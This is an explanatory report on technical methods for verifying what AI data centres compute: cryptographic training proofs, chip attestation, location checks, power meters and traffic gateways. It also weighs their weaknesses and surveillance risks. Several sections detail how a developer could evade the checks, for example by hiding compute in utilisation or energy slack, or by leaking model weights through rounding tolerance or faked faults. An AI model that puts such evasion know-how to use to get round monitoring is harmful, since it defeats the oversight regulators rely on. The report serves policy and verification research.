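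The design also does not yet cover much of current practice, including reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and models that use only part of their network for each token, as many of the largest now do. A regulator could therefore get a proof of pre-training and learn nothing about the later stage that may have added the most dangerous abilities. These gaps may close, since proofs of inference went from handling models with 13 billion parameters in 2024 to 400 billion in 2026. Still, *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for verifying a treaty are not ready to deploy.

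### What a valid proof would establish

Some claims about a training run are precise enough to prove, at least in principle, while others depend on facts outside it.

| Claim | Could a developer prove it? | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| The run used no more than a stated number of operations | Yes, with a running total | Computing spent on other runs, including failed ones |
| The developer followed its stated procedure | Yes, to a chosen level of confidence | Changes too small for the samples to catch |
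| A listed document was not in the training data | Yes, for exact copies | Edited or translated versions |
| Little of the data was of a prohibited kind | Yes, by sampling with an agreed filter | Small amounts, and material the filter misses |
| A reply came from a particular model | Yes, and working prototypes exist | How the developer trained that model |
| The rule prevents the harm | No | Whether a compliant model is dangerous |
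| No other training run exists | No | What the developer's other chips did |

To prove that a listed document is absent from its training data, a developer could sort the fingerprints of all its documents before committing to them. It would then reveal the two neighbouring fingerprints that the missing one would fall between. But changing a single comma gives a document a completely different fingerprint, so this method is better at showing that the data lacks a specific file than that it lacks a dangerous idea.

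To check for a whole category of material, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose applying a public filter to a random sample of the training documents. If the filter flags none of 300 documents, a regulator can be 95% confident that it would flag less than 1% of the whole collection. In a run the size of K2-Horizon's largest, 1% is about 150 billion tokens, which could include a large amount of virology text. Lowering the limit to one document in a million would take a sample of about three million. Shavit's trusted cluster has an advantage over a proof here, because it could run the filter on every document with a small fraction of the compute used for training.

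Cryptography can't make up for a badly chosen rule. A developer might prove that it used fewer than 10²⁵ operations and applied the approved filter, and still produce a model that can plan a cyberattack. The proof could do harm if officials took it as evidence that the model was safe. Such a proof also doesn't show where the training data came from. A company that trained on a rival model's answers could prove that it used exactly the files it had committed to, without revealing who or what had written them.

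Proving how one model was trained doesn't rule out that the developer trained a stronger one elsewhere. Shavit's inspections partly address this, because the developer has to explain every fingerprint that the inspectors find. But they cover only chips that are in the register and have working logs. To rule out a second run, a regulator has to know how many chips a data centre contains and what all of them were doing.

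## Can chips and sensors show what a data centre computed?

A regulator can check the chips or the equipment around them for evidence of what a data centre computed. The chips hold the most detail, but the developer controls them and another company made them. Meters and network devices record much less, though the regulator can choose, inspect and guard them itself.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

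Nvidia's recent AI chips support attestation. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* and a white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how it works:

1. When Nvidia makes a chip, it fuses a private signing key into the silicon. No software can read the key, whoever owns the machine.
2. As the chip starts up, it checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware (the chip's built-in control software) and loads nothing else.
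3. The chip signs a report on its hardware and firmware. The machine's main processor, from Intel or AMD, adds measurements of its own secure enclave.
4. A checking service compares both with a list of known good values.
5. If everything matches, a customer sends the machine the keys that decrypt its model or data.

Cloud customers use attestation to check a machine before they trust it with secrets. A regulator could read the attestation report to learn what software a developer's machine had started, but not what the software did afterwards. To show that, the developer would have to run a program that records the training, and attestation could then show that nobody had altered the program. The program would also have to identify the code, data and model even if the developer tried to disguise them, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

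The protection slows the chips somewhat. In Nvidia's tests with a 397-billion-parameter model, they produced 1% to 7.5% fewer tokens per second. Those tests covered a model answering requests, so training might slow down by a different amount.

### What the regulator has to trust

The regulator has to trust the manufacturer. A company that signs firmware could sign a version that gives false reports, and its government could order it to. Nvidia also runs the service that checks the reports. An American regulator might accept this, but a rival state probably wouldn't.

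The regulator also has to trust that nobody has found a way around the protection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that researchers repeatedly found weaknesses in Intel's older enclaves, known as SGX, either by observing side effects such as timing or by disturbing the hardware while it ran.

Physical access is the hardest problem. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia's protection covers basic physical attacks, such as a probe on the wires connecting a chip to the rest of the machine, but not sophisticated ones. That is reasonable for cloud customers, who mostly worry about hackers and dishonest staff. A regulator has to worry about the data centre's owner, who can work on a machine for months, so it would also need guards, seals or surprise inspections.

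Confidentiality can also make compute harder to measure. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that track its operations, memory use and network traffic, which would help a regulator check reported training compute. But Nvidia disables these performance counters in full confidential mode because they could reveal what a customer is doing. A regulator that wanted to measure compute while keeping customers' work secret would need a new counter that released only a total.

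### From one chip to a cluster

Confidential computing is the industry's name for running programs in secure enclaves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey of the field, reported that confidential computing did not yet work across several AI chips. The survey relied on a 2025 source, and Nvidia's documents show that the claim was already out of date.

| Chips | Largest protected group | Traffic between the chips |
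|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 8 | Not encrypted |
| B200 and B300 | 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, in one rack | Encrypted |

Nvidia left out encryption between H100s to improve performance. According to a reply on its developer forum, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a physical attack could expose the unencrypted traffic, though suitable equipment may be hard to get. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin rack encrypts every connection among its 72 AI chips and 36 main processors. Nvidia says the platform's chips are in full production.

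A rack is still small compared with a frontier training run. The 16,384 chips Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would fill 228 of these racks, and a regulator would need to know that all 228 reports came from machines working on the same run. In a June 2026 conference talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented a way to extend the protection to several machines. They also described the unsolved problems: manufacturers implement attestation differently, standards for judging the reports have gaps, and it is hard to prove that separately signed parts belong to one system. Without that proof, a dishonest machine could pass off an honest machine's report as its own.

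The survey's broader conclusion therefore still holds for now: attestation works better for a limited task, such as a confidential test of a model, than for a full frontier training run. But the number of chips it can cover has grown ninefold in one generation. It still covers only the machines that take part, and a regulator can't add a secret key to an older chip made without one.

### Checking where chips are

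Location checks could help find missing chips. A server sends a random number to a chip, which signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

Someone trying to cheat can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make the reply travel faster than light. To make a distant chip seem close, they would have to extract its key and install it in a device near the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and recent Nvidia chips could already sign the replies. The method is much better at identifying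 which country a chip is in than which building. It doesn't show what a chip is computing, though a registered chip that stopped replying would give a regulator a good reason to visit.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would require location checks on AI chips subject to export controls and make exporters report chips found in the wrong place. It targets smuggling, so it would do little to help a regulator learn about training inside the United States.

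### A supervisor beside every chip

A more ambitious proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (FlexHEG, 2025), would pair each AI chip with a separate "guarantee processor" inside a secure enclosure. The processor would monitor the instructions and data going to and from the chip and check them against agreed rules.

Such a device could do much of what a regulator wants, including keeping a single count of operations across many chips without double-counting, recording fingerprints of the training data, and helping show that a chip had not done certain things. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could blow fuses to disable the chip permanently. Manufacturers could build the device into new machines, or owners could add simpler versions to existing ones.

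FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be. Strong physical protection could take several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that everything entering or leaving a chip would have to pass through the device, and that nobody has published how much this would slow the chips down.

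One alternative design spreads 10,000 tiny security circuits over the chip itself. They would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors, but each circuit would be exposed. A manufacturer could also adapt the counters that chips already have, which is the cheapest option but the easiest to cheat, because firmware can access those counters. The survey suggests using the counters for cooperative domestic companies and enclosed processors for treaties.

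### Making the chip-hours add up

Regulators can check compliance without trusting the chips. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough by itself. One uses security features in the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The other two use equipment outside the chips. Network taps copy the data that chips exchange, so that a checker can compare it with the declared work. Analogue sensors measure physical quantities such as power, which helps establish how much computing took place.

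The sensors support compute accounting, which resembles the stock audits that nuclear inspectors carry out. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s and a regulator asks about a 30-day month. The chips had 72 million hours available (100,000 × 24 × 30). The developer declares:

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| One large training run | 40 |
| Answering customers | 18 |
| Small experiments | 4 |
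| Idle time and repairs | 3 |
| Total declared | 65 |
| Total available | 72 |
| Unexplained | 7 |

A gap of seven million chip-hours at 40% utilisation comes to about 10²⁵ operations, enough for a separate training run at the EU's threshold. The developer has to explain the gap, but it doesn't prove there was a secret run, because a clerk may have left out a customer.

A dishonest developer could try to hide the missing hours by reporting them as idle time, but power meters would show that the chips were running. It could instead add the seven million hours to the declared training run. To catch this, the regulator could rerun samples of the training on trusted machines and measure how long they take. If the samples imply that the full run needs only 40 million hours, not the declared 47 million, the regulator would see that the total was inflated.

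Utilisation is the weak point because a developer could run its chips more efficiently than it declares. If the declared run takes 40 million chip-hours at 35% utilisation, but the developer knows how to reach 40%, it could finish the same work in 35 million chip-hours and secretly use the other five million. The regulator therefore has to estimate how efficiently the work could have run, and the developer usually knows more about that than anyone else. Baker and colleagues list this estimate, suitable sensors and tamper-proof server cases among the things researchers still have to develop.

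### How much can a power meter rule out?

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter may offer a simple way to check computing use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that, in cooperative cloud settings, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested how well this works when the operator tries to disguise the workload.

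Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined a related problem. They assumed that an inspector has a perfect meter and knows that the declared work took place, then asked how much extra work a cheat could hide. The meter shows only total energy:

total energy = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

The difficulty is that energy per operation varies widely. On an Nvidia A100 chip, changing the number format altered it by a factor of about 13.5. Within one format, it varied by a factor of almost two depending on the numbers being multiplied, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying more varied numbers.

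Suppose a developer declares work in a 16-bit format. Kimpson and colleagues found that each operation in this format uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The inspector has to allow for the higher figure, since an honest developer might need that much energy. A dishonest developer could do the declared work at 1.10 picojoules per operation, leaving 1.09 for hidden work. The hidden operations that use the least energy, in an 8-bit format, take 0.51 picojoules each, so the developer could hide about two of them for every declared operation.

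The hidden work also has to fit on the chip. In the worst case for the inspector, declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. The other 58% can do 8-bit operations at twice the speed, which gives:

0.58 × 2 ≈ 1.16

The cheat could therefore hide slightly more operations than the chip could perform by running the declared format at full speed for the whole period. This is an upper limit, because there may be no real workload that can combine all the cheat's advantages. When Kimpson and colleagues built actual workloads that used the same energy as honest ones, they hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

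Extra information reduces the limit a great deal:

| What the inspector also knows or assumes | Upper limit on hidden work, as a share of chip capacity |
|---|---|
| Only the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the real model layers they tested | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 |

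Each row also assumes the conditions in the rows above it. Rerunning the work helps only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed, because a slower clock can reduce the energy each operation uses. If the clock speed is unknown, the limit stays at about 1. No suitable method of measuring it is ready for use, though an antenna beside the rack might be able to detect it.

The highest figure overstates the danger in one respect, because the hidden operations that used the least energy multiplied zeros, which accomplishes nothing, and frontier developers would probably need a 16-bit format for pre-training. If the inspector assumes that format, the limit falls from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 after a rerun. But the tests covered only one type of chip and took readings from its internal meter. A meter on a building's power supply would also measure cooling and other equipment, making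 hidden computation harder to detect.

Even the best result may not be good enough for a large data centre. If the 0.059 limit applied to 100,000 H100s, which nobody has tested, the hidden share would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a month. A power meter is still useful for catching a developer that falsely claims its chips were idle, but it can't establish by itself that no large training run took place.

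### Limiting what can leave the building

Two designs presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, focus instead on what leaves the data centre. A developer that secretly trains a model needs to get something out, whether the weights, the model's answers or the results of an experiment. If an inspector can explain everything that leaves, the developer can hide little.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes isolating the developer's machines so that all traffic passes through a device belonging to the inspector. The device records commitments to the encrypted traffic but cannot read it. Occasionally, the inspector picks an output at random, and the developer must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted that output.

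Information theory gives a way to measure how much of an output remains unexplained:

unexplained bits = −log₂(probability that the permitted computation gives the output)

A token that the permitted model was certain to produce carries no unexplained information. If the model had only a 50% chance of producing a token, the developer could have used the choice to send one secret bit. In a 1,000-token reply, about 14 bits remain unexplained if the model gives each token a 99% chance, compared with 1,000 bits if it gives each token a 50% chance.

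The design offers several ways to repeat the computation without exposing the model. The developer could rerun the computation inside an enclosure that the inspector controls, the inspector could rerun it inside one that the developer controls, or the developer could supply a zero-knowledge proof. The designers have planned a prototype but have no measurements yet.

The other design includes estimates of what could still slip through. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway that would work like this:

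1. The gateway sits on every data link between the cluster and the outside world.
2. It overwrites parts of each message's technical header where a sender could hide information. It uses random numbers that neither side can choose: each side commits to a number, both reveal theirs, and the gateway combines them.
3. It holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can send a code through their timing.
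4. It fingerprints the contents and sends only the fingerprints to the inspector. A piece of glass that splits the light in the cable gives the developer a copy, so the developer can confirm that nothing else was sent.
5. Later, the inspector picks fingerprints at random. The developer has to load the matching data into a secure facility, which repeats the work and checks the result.

Random sampling keeps this practical, because 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreported one record in a thousand.

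The optical splitter lets each side observe what the other side's equipment does without being able to interfere, so both rely on physics rather than on a shared chip. The design still assumes that someone guards the building, that no hidden cable or radio transmitter bypasses the gateway, and that the developer keeps every input and output for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues focus on clusters that answer customers' questions. A commenter on Cankaya's LessWrong post about a related system suspected that such monitoring would rule out training across several data centres, but thought it might work if inspectors monitored all of them and matched the fingerprints leaving one with those arriving at another.

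### The room that remains

The gateway's largest gap is in the model's own replies. The inspector has to tolerate small rounding differences in a rerun, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cheat could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

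At that rate, the largest K2-Horizon model's 758 gigabytes of weights could leave in about 42 hours. This is a worst case in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the cheat controls every reply. But it shows that the gateway could not yet stop a determined developer from extracting a secretly trained model.

Exact reruns would close most of this gap. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* finds that modern software for running models can reproduce its output exactly without slowing down, provided the developer records enough about how the software processed each request. The inspector would need either identical hardware or software that imitates it precisely.

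A developer could hide much less data in faked hardware faults. It could cut off a reply at a chosen word and blame a fault. At the failure rates Meta reported for Llama 3, a cluster of this size would have about 96 faults a day. If each cut-off point can encode 13 bits, the developer could send a little over 1,000 bits a day without exceeding the normal fault rate.

That is useless for stealing weights, but it could be enough for secret research. A developer that secretly trained 1,000 small models to find the best training method would need only ten bits to report which one did best. It could also hide instructions in ordinary customer requests, because the design doesn't restrict incoming data. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors need other methods, such as compute accounting or taps between the chips, to detect hidden work that produces very short results.

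None of these figures comes from a working gateway. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of one in software. The simulation handled 39 million bits a second, while one of the links they have in mind carries 100 billion. They point to network equipment that already works at such speeds, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

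Another proposal is to check that a data centre is not doing frontier training. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that answering customers' requests naturally has a property that frontier training cannot have. An inspector could check for that property without learning the developer's secrets. This would suit a data centre that claims only to serve customers, but regulators would need a different check for a developer that openly trains models.

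### Ready technology and unfinished designs

The methods differ widely in how soon a regulator could use them and in what they would expose.

| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | Can owners add it to existing chips? | Main risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | On sale for machines and racks, with open problems for large clusters | Only if the chip has the feature | The manufacturer or its government could abuse its control |
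| Location checks | Near-term | Yes, on chips that can sign replies | Someone could use the result to disable the chip |
| FlexHEG | Years away at full strength | Simpler versions only | It could double as an off switch |
| Power meters | Available, but weak against a determined cheat | Yes | Detailed readings could reveal the workload |
| Taps between chips | Analysis unsolved, equipment still in development | Some versions | The data could include the model itself |
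| Gateway | Design and partial simulation | Yes | A fault could interrupt the service |

Developers and governments are more likely to accept equipment that adds little to the price of a data centre. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) sets a target of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. It is a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to restrict AI development. Cankaya also aims for equipment that governments could install within weeks or months using parts already on the market. Nobody has built the whole system, so its actual cost is unknown.

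False alarms could also undermine an agreement. A mismatch might come from cheating, a software error or a random bit flip. The agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let cheaters go undetected. Cankaya proposes that both sides study typical errors beforehand and agree on a series of deeper investigations. Another reader of his post objected that no procedure can make up for a detector that raises too many false alarms, which seems right. Engineers would have to measure the false alarm rate in a working data centre before a treaty relied on the system.

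### Who watches the monitoring equipment?

Equipment that monitors a data centre could also be used to spy on it. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers worked out a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic emissions. A sensor that can identify hidden work might therefore also reveal legitimate secrets. Taps between chips are even riskier, because the data passing through them can include parts of the model.

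The main safeguard is to keep the data on the developer's premises. In Cankaya's proposed system, secrets never leave the building, even in encrypted form. The inspector gets fingerprints and the agreed results, and the developer checks every outgoing signal. Sensors that detect hidden radio transmitters would send the inspector only an alarm. Inspectors could also bribe staff or smuggle something out, so Cankaya suggests that the developer insist on teams from different backgrounds who watch one another.

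These precautions are more convincing than a promise not to look, since the developer can test them. They also reduce what a regulator could lose in a hack like the one at the bank supervisor OCC, because a thief can do very little with fingerprints. But a spy agency could buy the same equipment and practise attacking it in private. Cankaya therefore wants open attempts to break the system before anyone installs it, and several independent layers of protection so that a single weakness isn't enough to defeat it.

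A more political objection is that chips could be controlled remotely. Some proposals would require each chip to have a regularly renewed licence, and one would cut a chip's speed to 1% of normal when its licence expired. A government that controlled the licences could shut down another country's AI industry during an unrelated dispute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this as the main obstacle to such schemes and predicts that many states will find it unacceptable.

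Supporters reply that several governments could share control, so that none could disable a chip alone. This would make abuse harder, but nobody has designed the arrangement in detail, and a majority of governments could still act against one they disliked. Baker and colleagues recommend particular caution with tools that both check compliance and enforce it. They would also limit monitoring to large-scale computing, to reduce the information and power inspectors gain.

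A regulator that only wants to know what a data centre did doesn't need an off switch, and leaving it out would remove the strongest reason to refuse the equipment. Power meters and passive taps can't stop a chip from working. The gateway is riskier because all the data centre's traffic has to pass through it, so anyone who could make it fail could cut off the service. The developer would want spare gateways and a right to keep operating under closer inspection while engineers repaired a broken one.
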